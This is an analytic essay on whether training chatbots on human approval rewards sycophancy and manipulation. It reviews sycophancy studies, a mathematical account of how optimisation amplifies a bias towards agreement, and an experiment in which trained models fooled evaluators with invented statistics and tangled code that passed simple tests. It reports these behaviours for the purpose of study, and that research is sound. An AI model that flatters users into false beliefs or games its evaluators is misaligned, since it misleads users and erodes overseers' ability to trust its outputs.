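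The critic can fairly say that a process this sensitive to its raters doesn't follow reasons on its own. The defender can reply that the developer is committed to reasons, and so tests annotators, gives them enough time and throws out careless work. This reply is only as good as those measures. If a developer would drop them as soon as cheaper ratings produced an equally popular chatbot, the developer's concern for reasons depends on popularity too.

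A stricter reading of Klenk would require more than a reliable link. In his preprint, manipulators may find it useful to reveal reasons, but they never want to do so for its own sake. Klenk gives the example of Mr Spock, the strictly logical character from *Star Trek*. Someone who can influence Spock only by sending him written proofs will always reveal reasons to him. Klenk thinks this person could still be manipulating Spock, because sound methods can serve bad purposes. To cover the case, he adds the condition that any method the influencer might have chosen would have revealed reasons. As worded, though, this condition is also met, since Spock only ever receives proofs. The fault Klenk has in mind must therefore lie in what the influencer ultimately wants, which no test of alternative methods will find.

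If raters never approved of a bad argument, a chatbot trained on their approval would be in the position of Spock's correspondent. One could still complain that nobody involved valued reasons for their own sake, but users would get sound arguments every time, and it is hard to see what they would have lost. The requirement to value reasons for their own sake is also hard to apply to a machine. On Klenk's functional reading, a machine can have a purpose, but having a purpose in this sense does not involve valuing anything for its own sake. If the requirement excluded every system that lacks final ends, all chatbots would fail it, a result Klenk wants to avoid.

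Klenk does not require benevolence. He writes that a marketeer whose poster describes the real benefits of a new medicine need not care about the goals of everyone who passes it. For a chatbot, the most useful equivalent of valuing reasons is a check that does not depend on approval. A developer who removes a misleading kind of reply that raters like is treating reasons as more than a way to please them.

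### A comparison with peer review

Scientific peer review shows why following reasons indirectly can be good enough. A researcher who cares only about promotion may still publish sound papers, because referees who know the field are likely to reject unsound ones. Readers can rely on the journal without investigating each author's motives. If referees can make such a researcher's papers trustworthy, careful annotators might also make a chatbot's answers trustworthy, even though the chatbot has no motives.

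The comparison fails because referees read the paper that the journal publishes, but annotators don't read the reply that the user gets. They read a sample of earlier replies, usually to different questions. They may have judged replies about the breakfast van very carefully and never seen anything like the user's question about a pension.

Referees also explain their objections, and authors have to answer them, whereas the training process gets only the rater's choice from a standard comparison. Once a paper is published, other scientists can try to refute it in public. A user usually reads a chatbot's reply alone, so nobody else can catch its mistakes.

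### Four kinds of claim

The defence works best when the rater can check the claim being judged. A rater can check the limit of 40 deliveries, for example, because the conversation contains the necessary figures. A rater who multiplies 40 by £2 and subtracts £150 has the same reason as the user to reject the plan, and approves of the candid reply because it gives that reason.

Raters may still not check. They may also confirm a fact without noticing that it gives a slanted impression. In one of Gorin's examples, a doctor wants a very ill 90-year-old patient to decline a scarce treatment. He tells her, truthfully, that 10 per cent of patients do not survive it, because he knows she would insist on having it if he said that 90 per cent do. She declines. A rater who looked up the figure would find it correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar worry about food labels and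 other purely informational nudges, where the choice of which facts to present might itself be manipulative. Comparing two replies gives raters some protection, but only if the replies present the facts differently.

Now suppose the user asks what the local council charges for a street-trading licence. One reply gives £900 and another gives £400, both in the same confident tone. An annotator in another country, with two minutes for the task, cannot tell which is right. Even a conscientious annotator who wants to reward truth will have to choose on some other basis, such as a neater layout or a more official-sounding phrase, that has no reliable connection with the fee. In this case, the link from reasons to approval fails.

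The defence has a partial answer, because raters can still judge some things about a claim that they cannot check. They can see whether a reply names its source, says that fees vary or refers the user to the council, and they have good grounds to reward those features. Developers can also make some of these claims checkable by giving raters more time, tools or expert colleagues, or by having a second model argue against the first, as in experiments with debate. Without such help, raters told to prefer the truthful reply would need knowledge that they do not have.

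A rater who is already mistaken creates a different problem. Suppose a user asks whether forming a limited company would protect their house if the business failed. The accurate reply is that it generally would, but not against a loan the user has personally guaranteed. A rater who believes that a limited company always protects its owner's house will think the exception is an error and prefer the reply that leaves it out. The more seriously the rater takes the instruction to reward truth, the more heavily they will mark down the accurate reply.

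If raters make different mistakes, some will cancel out across many comparisons, but a misconception that most raters share will not. A good reply might instead change the rater's mind by explaining how a personal guarantee works. This would be the most impressive form of indirect reason-tracking, since approval would follow a reason the rater had not previously recognised, but it depends on the rater being open to correction. Klenk imagines a voter whose views about whom to trust prevent him from taking in the evidence for the better candidate. A friend wins him over by appealing to his fondness for donkeys, the symbol of that candidate's party. Klenk is unsure whether this counts as manipulation. Either way, approval training will favour such appeals if they win over mistaken raters more often than explanations do.

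The last kind of claim is about the rater's own conduct. Suppose the user has already resigned without telling their partner, who shares the savings, and asks whether that was reasonable. The user knows the facts better than any annotator could, but has a stake in the answer. A reply explaining why the partner might feel betrayed gives the user a good reason to apologise, and the user may give it a thumbs-down because of that. An annotator reading the same exchange has no such stake, but may also prefer replies that agree with the user. Researchers have tested this directly.

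Disapproval is hard to interpret in these cases. Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that checks a user's purchases and tells them they should be ashamed of ordering a particular meal. The user might reject the message because it is cruel, or because it is uncomfortably accurate about the meal. The thumbs-down would be the same either way, and training on it would discourage the useful part of the message along with the cruelty.

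Training on approval offers some protection against manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten manipulative tactics, including making someone feel guilty, sulking, damaging their confidence, charming them and exaggerating the advantages of what the manipulator wants them to do. People generally dislike guilt trips and sulking, so a chatbot that used them on its raters would probably lose their approval. Training on users' ratings should therefore discourage manipulation by pressure, but not charm or exaggeration, which are pleasant to receive.

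### What each side has to show

Settling this dispute requires pairs of replies in which one has better reasons and the other is more pleasing, because both sides expect training to favour a reply that has both qualities. Researchers could collect such pairs for each kind of claim, ask experts beforehand which reply has the better reasons, and count how often ordinary raters choose it.

To support the charge, the critic has to show that raters often choose an agreeable reply over a better-argued one, that such comparisons are common in real training data, and that the trained model follows the raters' choices. A few striking conversations are not enough to show this. The defender has to show that raters usually choose the better-argued reply even when a more pleasing one is available, including under the time pressure and pay of ordinary rating work. Where raters fail to do so, the defender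 has to identify something else in the training that corrects the result.

Klenk suggests using causal models to make his counterfactual comparison. Philosophers can only imagine what a politician would do with different voters, but developers can train the same starting model twice, once on careful ratings and once on careless ones, and measure how much the replies differ.

Klenk treats each act of influence as either manipulation or not, but a training run shapes an enormous number of replies. The same chatbot might explain a delivery limit because raters had checked the sums and state a licence fee because the figure had sounded right. How often approval fails to match good reasons is therefore more informative than a single verdict on the whole system, and it will differ with the source of the ratings. For annotators' comparisons, the defender most needs evidence about claims that the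 annotators could not check or were mistaken about. For users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the defender most needs evidence about replies that criticise those users.

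## Whether human raters prefer agreement to truth

The defence of approval training depends on raters usually choosing the better-argued reply, even when a more agreeable one is available. Researchers can check this against records of raters' choices, such as HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which crowdworkers compared pairs of chatbot replies and picked the more helpful one.

### Matching the user's beliefs

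Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts the crowdworker's choice from those comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

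Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature mattered to raters. Reward models use the same curve, with a single hidden score in place of the named features. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back, about the same share as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

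Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of which reply raters preferred, but no single feature had a large effect. The strongest changed a reply's chance of being preferred by about 6 percentage points, so a reply that matched the user's beliefs would beat an otherwise equal one at most about 56 per cent of the time. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

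This result is limited because the feature covers any match with the user's beliefs, true or false. For example, a reply should agree with a user who thinks that regular sleep helps memory. The model partly accounts for this by including GPT-4's view of which reply was more truthful, but it does not isolate the cases in which the user was wrong.

A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues tested whether people prefer agreement to truth. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that Georgia produces the most peaches in the United States. For each one, a model wrote a reply that agreed with the mistaken user and another that explained the mistake. The researchers made the agreeing replies as persuasive as they could by generating 4,096 versions and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. One reply claimed that the sun really is yellow when seen from space and looks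 white in NASA's photographs only because of camera filters.

Five crowdworkers judged each pair of replies. They were not the people who held the misconception, and they could not look anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, which were those the chatbot Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true. On the hardest, the average crowdworker preferred the false reply in over 35 per cent of cases, and the reward model used to train Claude 2 did so more often.

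Like the annotator who has to guess what a council charges for a street-trading licence, these raters had no stake in the answer, so vanity probably did not mislead them. They couldn't tell a sound explanation from a convincing false one. Combining all five votes helped, as expected. If five raters each err independently 35 per cent of the time, the majority errs about 24 per cent of the time, but the gain disappears if they all make the same mistake.

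The experiment was a stress test, since an ordinary comparison does not include the most persuasive falsehood out of 4,096. But training with strong optimisation also selects for whatever scores well, so the test may be more informative about a heavily trained model than about the replies raters usually see.

### Separating warranted agreement from flattery

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to measure only undeserved agreement with users. They did the work at Meta, which develops chatbots and would benefit from a finding that human ratings do not cause sycophancy. Three of them also helped create Community Alignment, which had the best results of the datasets they examined.

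They define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing what users claim, want or believe about themselves when a good reply would correct or qualify it. In one of their examples, a landlord ignored black mould for six months and the tenant's daughter developed breathing problems. The tenant now plans to open several accounts and post fake reviews to destroy the landlord's ratings. A reply can rightly agree that the landlord behaved badly, but endorsing the fake reviews would be sycophantic.

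A language model gives each of the user's claims one of seven labels, including valid, invalid, unsupported and contested. It also gives the reply an agreeability score from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The score does not depend on whether the user deserved agreement. A separate flag for inappropriate agreement is based on the type of reply and the label on the claim.

Three of the researchers labelled 299 replies by hand, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 92 per cent. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement where the majority did not, so it is more likely to exaggerate the problem than to miss it. On another 99 examples, it matched the agreed verdict of five experienced annotators 93 per cent of the time. But when two other language models graded the same pairs of replies, any two of the three graders agreed on which reply was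 more agreeable, or that the two were level, in only 54 to 61 per cent of pairs. Random errors like these usually make a real difference look smaller than it is.

The researchers sampled up to 50,000 conversations from each of three datasets and kept the 41,783 in which the user had made at least one claim. The datasets were HH-RLHF, votes from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, in which annotators in five countries each picked the best of four replies. The researchers report a margin, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. A positive margin means that raters leaned towards agreement.

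| Margin, in percentage points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid claims about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In every dataset, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable reply about 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment. When the other two graders judged agreeableness, raters also preferred the more agreeable reply more often than not in all three datasets.

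Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that these figures weaken the simple account in which raters teach models to flatter. Raters who liked agreement for its own sake should favour it even when the user is wrong, but the margins are often large where the user is right and agreeing is good advice. The preferred reply was also less likely to challenge the user without justification, by 4.1 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.5 in HH-RLHF, so part of the apparent taste for agreement is a reasonable dislike of unwarranted contradiction.

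The argument works well for HH-RLHF and Community Alignment but poorly for Chatbot Arena, where the margin for invalid moral claims is higher than for valid factual ones. The researchers report a figure only if it rests on more than 100 comparisons. In samples near that minimum, chance alone could shift a margin by ten points or more, so it might explain both +3.4 and −2.3, but +23.4 is harder to explain that way.

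*ELEPHANT* (2025) gives some independent support to the idea that raters reward warmth more than substance. In 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets, the preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation. *FIGS* (2026) points out that the validation measure counts any acknowledgement of feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean worse advice.

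The result on framing can also be read in a less comforting way. In the same study, chatbots accepted the user's framing in 90 per cent of their replies to such requests, compared with 60 per cent for people. When both replies accept a mistaken premise, raters cannot choose a correction, however much they would value one.

### Why a small bias can matter

Raters can be much less biased than the model they help to train. The 59–41 preference for agreeable replies is close to the 60–40 split that strong optimisation pressure magnified in the van example.

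A reward model must also score conversations that no rater has seen. If raters usually chose the response that agreed with the user because the user was right, the reward model may learn only to favor agreement, and then reward it when users are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility. They did not train models on the preference data, so their figures describe raters' choices, not how those choices affect a chatbot.

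### Agreement that does not come from raters

Chatbots can learn to agree with users before any rater compares their replies. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the models scored at least 92 per cent as high on three tests of sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

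Judging by the models' internal activity, winning replies in the preference data leaned further towards sycophancy than losing ones. But the example replies for supervised fine-tuning leaned at least as far in two of the three models, and the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many of them. Yang and colleagues caution that larger models, which had already gone through preference training, wrote a sizeable part of those examples. Human approval may therefore have shaped the examples indirectly.

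AI judges can also reward agreement over truth. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 attractive values, including supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and had Claude Opus write a marking rubric for each. The rubric for social harmony favoured replies that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on an AI judge's scores. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test cases on average under these rubrics, compared with 36.9 per cent under rubrics that favoured the opposite values. Because the researchers picked the values to produce this effect, the experiment shows only that rubrics can encourage inappropriate agreement. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased it and others reduced it.

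Personalisation had a larger effect and involved no training. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average across 14 finished models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were synthetic and their messages were designed to elicit agreement, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. Even so, when a chatbot flatters a user it remembers, its memory of that user may be as much the cause as its training on human ratings.

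### Who rates, and with what instructions

The three datasets used different kinds of raters. On Chatbot Arena, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, visitors vote on replies to their own prompts, so the voter is the person whose claims the replies discuss. HH-RLHF crowdworkers played the part of the user and chose the more helpful reply. Community Alignment sampled annotators across countries to study how values differ.

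If a personal stake makes people favour agreement, the effect should be strongest when the stakes are high and askers judge the replies themselves. On Chatbot Arena, the margin in favour of agreement rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones. In HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9, and in Community Alignment it stayed close to zero. This pattern is what one would expect if vanity or hope affects people judging their own affairs. But the datasets also differ in topics and in the models that wrote the replies, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not have askers and outsiders judge the same replies.

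Chatbot Arena users, who vote on replies to their own questions, can reward either correction or agreement, depending on what they want. When users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, they slightly preferred the less agreeable reply (a margin of −3.5). When they made contested claims and seemed to want validation, they preferred the more agreeable reply (+18.8).

Results also varied with the raters' nationality. Among annotators in the United States, Community Alignment shows a margin of +10.1 for invalid factual claims and −14.2 for contested claims that users made about themselves. The first figure rests on only 375 pairs, from about 125 choices, but it is a reason not to treat the dataset's small overall margin as proof that its protocol removes the bias.

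Instructions can direct raters' attention to particular faults. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how DeepMind researchers asked raters whether replies broke specific rules, such as one against giving financial advice. In its early work, Anthropic selected annotators mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues, not for their agreement about which replies were better. The company hoped that a large, diverse set of judgements would be worth as much as a smaller set with more checks. The resulting dataset, HH-RLHF, shows what one developer thought adequate, but it is a poor guide to what the careful annotators in the defence would do.

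Hiring experts is an obvious remedy, but self-reported expertise is not much use by itself. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether annotators could tell if "they" refers to one person or several. Crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English scored 68.5 per cent, against 69.0 per cent for those who did not. Students recruited locally by the researchers scored 80.8 per cent. The task did not involve flattery, but the results suggest that developers should test annotators' skills directly.

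The choice of annotators can also change the verdict. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotators have no settled opinion on the questions they are asked and form one on the spot. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's judgement about harmfulness on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

Public voting sites have less control over who takes part and how carefully they read. At the small, four-day *RSI Arena* (2026), only 1,291 of 1,685 votes passed checks that included whether the voter had time to read both answers. In a later round with the same reading-time rule, 1,319 of 1,444 passed, so the problem varies. Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government, has collected about 137,000 decisive votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) stresses that its ranking measures preference, not factual accuracy, and that earlier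 work has linked preferences to the length and position of replies. This doesn't mean voters are superficial, because a clear layout can make a reply better.

Developers have reasons to care about such votes. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena's ranking, found that some developers privately tested many variants of a model there and published only the best performer. About 18 per cent of the Chatbot Arena conversations that Bhattacharjee's team graded included a moral or interpersonal claim, so a variant would have gained some votes by readily taking the user's side in a quarrel.

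### Where the defence's premise holds

The Meta study comes closest to testing better reasons against a more pleasing reply in the comparisons where the grader flagged only one reply for inappropriate agreement. The published shares imply that raters preferred the flagged reply in about 58 per cent of these comparisons in HH-RLHF, 55 per cent in Chatbot Arena and 50 per cent in Community Alignment. Grading errors pull these figures towards 50, and some flagged replies may have won because they were fuller or clearer. But if raters reliably preferred better reasons, the flagged reply should have lost most of the time, and it did not in any of the datasets.

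Bhattacharjee and colleagues find no strong taste for flattery in Community Alignment, but that is not enough for the defence. Raters who have no preference between deserved and undeserved agreement would not push a chatbot towards flattery, but they would not push it towards good reasons either.

The evidence that raters prefer truth is strongest for claims they can check or already know enough to judge. Crowdworkers mostly rejected persuasive falsehoods when the misconception was easy, and raters tended to favour replies that agreed with users who were right. Even this evidence is more about what raters know than what they bother to work out. For the van that can reach only 40 customers, the closest figure comes from Community Alignment, in which American annotators judged replies to invalid claims about users' own plans and work. They favoured agreement by a margin of +7.0, but the sample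 of 186 pairs is too small to rule out chance.

When raters cannot check a claim, they tend to prefer truth to agreement, but this tendency weakens as the questions get harder. Developers can strengthen it by pooling several judgements and letting raters look things up. The crowdworkers in the misconception experiment could not look things up.

The premise is weakest when users rate replies to claims about their own conduct. The best evidence for this is the Chatbot Arena margin of +23.4 for invalid moral and interpersonal claims, a pattern that would arise if users resent criticism and reward chatbots that take their side. Outside judges show little or no such bias in the other two datasets, but their judgement is imperfect too. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) had three experts, including a professor who had led hundreds of workshops on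 the subject, rate supportive conversations, and they often had reasonable disagreements. A developer can find raters with no stake in whether a user should have told their partner before resigning, but those raters may not agree on which reply is better.

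## How training amplifies what raters reward

Raters favour agreement only slightly, but a chatbot trained on their choices can favour it much more. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show when this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, such as that unused muscle turns into fat, and divide the possible replies into those that agree and those that correct the user. They count a reply as sycophantic if it endorses the false belief, unless the model would have made the same mistake without any hint from the user.

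### Reweighting the starting model

The analysis begins with the formula for the trained model, but Shapira and colleagues write the coefficient the other way up:

$$\pi^{*}_{\beta}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

$Z_x(\beta)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. This β is 1 divided by the earlier β, so a larger β now means more optimisation pressure, and the 0.2 in the van example becomes 5.

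Suppose that before preference training a model endorses a certain false belief in 30 per cent of its replies and corrects it in the rest. Every agreeing reply scores 1 and every correction scores 0, the gap a reward model would learn if raters chose the agreeing reply 73 per cent of the time. At β = 1, training multiplies the weight of the agreeing replies by 2.72 and leaves the weight of the corrections unchanged. The agreeing replies then weigh 0.3 × 2.72, or 0.82, against 0.7 for the corrections, so they make up 54 per cent of replies. At β = 2, the multiplier is 7.39 and their share rises to 76 per cent.

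| Agreement before training | Replies that score 1 point higher | After, β = 1 | After, β = 2 | After, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Agreeing | 54% | 76% | 98% |
| 30% | Correcting | 14% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 1% | Agreeing | 2.7% | 7% | 60% |

The same procedure that raises agreement in the first row cuts it by more than half in the second, because the scores alone decide the direction. For prompts where replies either agree or correct, the size of the shift is

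$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $p$ is the agreement rate before training, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing replies and $m_0$ is the same average over the corrections. Agreement rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

The factor $p(1-p)$ explains the third row. It is 0.21 when the model starts at 30 per cent and about 0.01 when it starts at 1 per cent, so a model that already sticks to the facts has little agreement to amplify. Shapira and colleagues say that a low starting rate effectively eliminates the effect. This is true under moderate pressure, but when the scores differ by a full point, β = 5 still takes the model from 1 per cent to 60. The starting rate depends on earlier stages of training, and Yang and colleagues found that these can teach a good deal of sycophancy before any rater compares two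 replies.

When scores vary within each group, the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ can behave very differently from the average scores. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95 per cent of the agreeing replies score 0 and the most charming 5 per cent score 4. The agreeing replies average only 0.2, and under weak training (β = 0.5) agreement falls from 30 to 26 per cent. At β = 1 it rises to 37 per cent, and at β = 2 it reaches 90 per cent, almost all of it from the charming replies. In the paper's own example, the reverse happens, and a few outstanding corrections win out under strong training. Strong training favours the highest-scoring replies, whether they agree or correct, so it matters a great deal whether the most persuasive reply a model can produce is flattering or honest.

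Developers can also raise scores without further training by generating several replies and sending the one that scores highest. If agreeing replies always outscore corrections, the user sees a correction only when every generated reply is one. For the model that agrees 30 per cent of the time, the chance that four replies are all corrections is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, so agreement again rises to 76 per cent.

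### From raters' choices to the scores

Optimisation amplifies a gap in the scores but does not create it, and Shapira and colleagues trace the gap back to the raters. Their calculation uses only mixed pairs, which compare an agreeing reply with a correction. For each pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply, which is the score difference that would produce those odds under the Bradley–Terry model. A 50 per cent chance of preferring the agreeing reply gives 0, a 60 per cent chance gives 0.41 and a 73 per cent chance gives 1. The average over all mixed pairs is the raters' bias on that prompt. If their choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, this bias equals the average score gap, so training under weak optimisation pressure increases agreement when the bias is positive.

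The bias can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. For example, if 90 per cent of the agreeing replies are mildly supportive and beat corrections 60 per cent of the time, while the other 10 per cent are so fawning that they win only 1 per cent of the time, raters choose agreement in 54 per cent of mixed pairs. But the average log-odds is about −0.09, because the fawning replies lose by such a wide margin. Very weak training would therefore reduce agreement slightly. At β = 1, however, agreement rises from 30 to 37 per cent, because training nearly eliminates the fawning replies and makes the mild ones more common, so penalising crude flattery may mainly teach a model to flatter more tactfully.

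Real preferences need not fit the Bradley–Terry model. For example, raters may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The paper shows that the conclusion still holds if the bias is large compared with the reward model's error. If all the probabilities lie between 10 and 90 per cent and the reward model is off by 2 percentage points on average, a bias above about 0.22 guarantees a positive gap. Raters would produce a bias of that size if they chose agreement about 56 per cent of the time in every mixed pair.

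The bias favors whatever the user believes, not one side of an issue. A dataset with equal numbers of users on opposing sides would therefore still teach the reward model that agreement is good.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might have such a bias. A rater may choose the kinder or more face-saving reply without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same false belief and prefer the reply that confirms it. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues call this author-coupled labelling and conjecture that it leads to more sycophantic reward models and chatbots than labelling by independent raters does.

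Invented figures show how much could depend on who rates the replies. Suppose 30 per cent of people hold a misconception, and they choose the reply that agrees with it 80 per cent of the time, while others choose it 30 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the model starts at 30 per cent agreement and that β = 1. If users who hold the misconception rate the replies to their own questions, the agreeing reply wins 80 per cent of comparisons and the model's agreement rises to 63 per cent. If raters come from the general population, the agreeing reply wins 45 per cent of comparisons and the model's agreement falls to 26 per cent.

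The paper does not test the conjecture. The lean towards agreement on moral claims in Chatbot Arena is consistent with the conjecture but does not settle it. A developer could test it by having askers and outsiders judge the same replies, then fitting a separate reward model to each group's choices. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come, by design, from the person who wrote the prompt, so if the conjecture holds, it counts most heavily against training on them.

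### A penalty for agreement

Knowing how the amplification works suggests a way to cancel it. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty λ from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the first worked example, $m_1$ is $e^{\beta}$ and $m_0$ is 1, so the penalty λ is 1 at every level of pressure. Subtracting 1 from the reward for agreeing replies makes it equal to the reward for corrections, and agreement returns to 30 per cent. In the example with the charming 5 per cent, the penalty is 0 at β = 0.5, because training already reduces agreement there, about 0.3 at β = 1 and about 1.5 at β = 2. Of all the models that agree with false beliefs no more than the starting model did, the penalised one is closest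 to the model ordinary training would have produced, so it should keep most of what raters taught it about other things.

The penalty only returns the model to where it started, so the model in the example would still endorse the false belief in three replies out of ten. It also requires developers to know which user beliefs are false and to detect agreement reliably. That is hard because people often imply a view without stating it, and a reply can endorse one just by choosing which facts to mention. A model trained hard against a faulty detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the paper proposes a single one for all prompts with false beliefs.

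Shapira and colleagues did not train a chatbot with their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who found in 2024 that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduces sycophancy when a system picks the best of several replies. This gives the basic method some support, but nobody has shown that the minimal version preserves more of a model's usefulness than a cruder one.

A developer who used the penalty would be overruling raters for the sake of truth, which is the kind of check that Klenk's criterion seems to call for. But the penalty depends on agreement, not reasons, so a reply of just "No, that's wrong" avoids it as easily as one that explains the mistake.

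### How often agreement scores higher

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from several benchmarks and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"). In others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when instructed to support the user's view and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Open reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all 128 replies.

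The reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, but on roughly 30 to 40 per cent the agreeing replies had the higher average score, so training would push the chatbot towards agreeing instead of correcting the user. The share was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The figure is only a rough estimate of how often raters' approval conflicts with truth. The two instructions may have produced different styles, and a reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would favour the agreeing replies for that reason alone. In some of the listed prompts, the user suggests the correct answer, and one of the published examples asks for the model's favourite colour, so agreeing is not an error in such cases. The companies behind the best-known chatbots use larger, often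 private reward models, which may do better or worse.

In a second experiment, the researchers separated prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher from prompts where they had scored lower. They then had another model generate increasing numbers of replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies grew, agreement rose in the first group and fell in the second, as the theory predicts. Because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the replies, the test shows mainly that its preferences carried over to replies from a different model. A chatbot that had gone through full reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from. The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, which real training lacks.

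### Persuading evaluators of wrong answers

A chatbot can win approval by agreeing with the rater, but also by arguing well for a wrong answer when the rater has no opinion. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* examined this second approach in 2024, using 7-billion-parameter models, which are small and dated by current standards.

In the reading task, a model was given a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained it with a reward model fitted either to Chatbot Arena votes or to people's judgements of similar arguments. In the programming task, a model wrote code to solve a problem. There were too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so the researchers rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with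 a few simple tests. Passing these tests matched evaluators' verdicts better than the code's true correctness did.

The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training, without saying which were which. Readers had three minutes for each question and programmers had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgments. Training barely changed how often the models were right.

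| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

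Readers who judged the second model's arguments did worse than if they had guessed between the two possible answers, which would give an error rate of 50 per cent. The trained reading models invented more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less. One made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read. One such program passed every test its evaluator devised but only 27 per cent of the official tests, compared with 58 per cent for the program the model wrote before training.

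Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR Blogposts site. They had meant to build on the experiment but noticed that their trained model chose the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time. They found that the code had cut the passages, which average about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text), to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could not assess whether an answer was correct. Training therefore could not teach the model to answer correctly, only to argue more persuasively.

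Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation, the task-specific version or the programming task, in which the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they think the original effect sizes are probably much too large.

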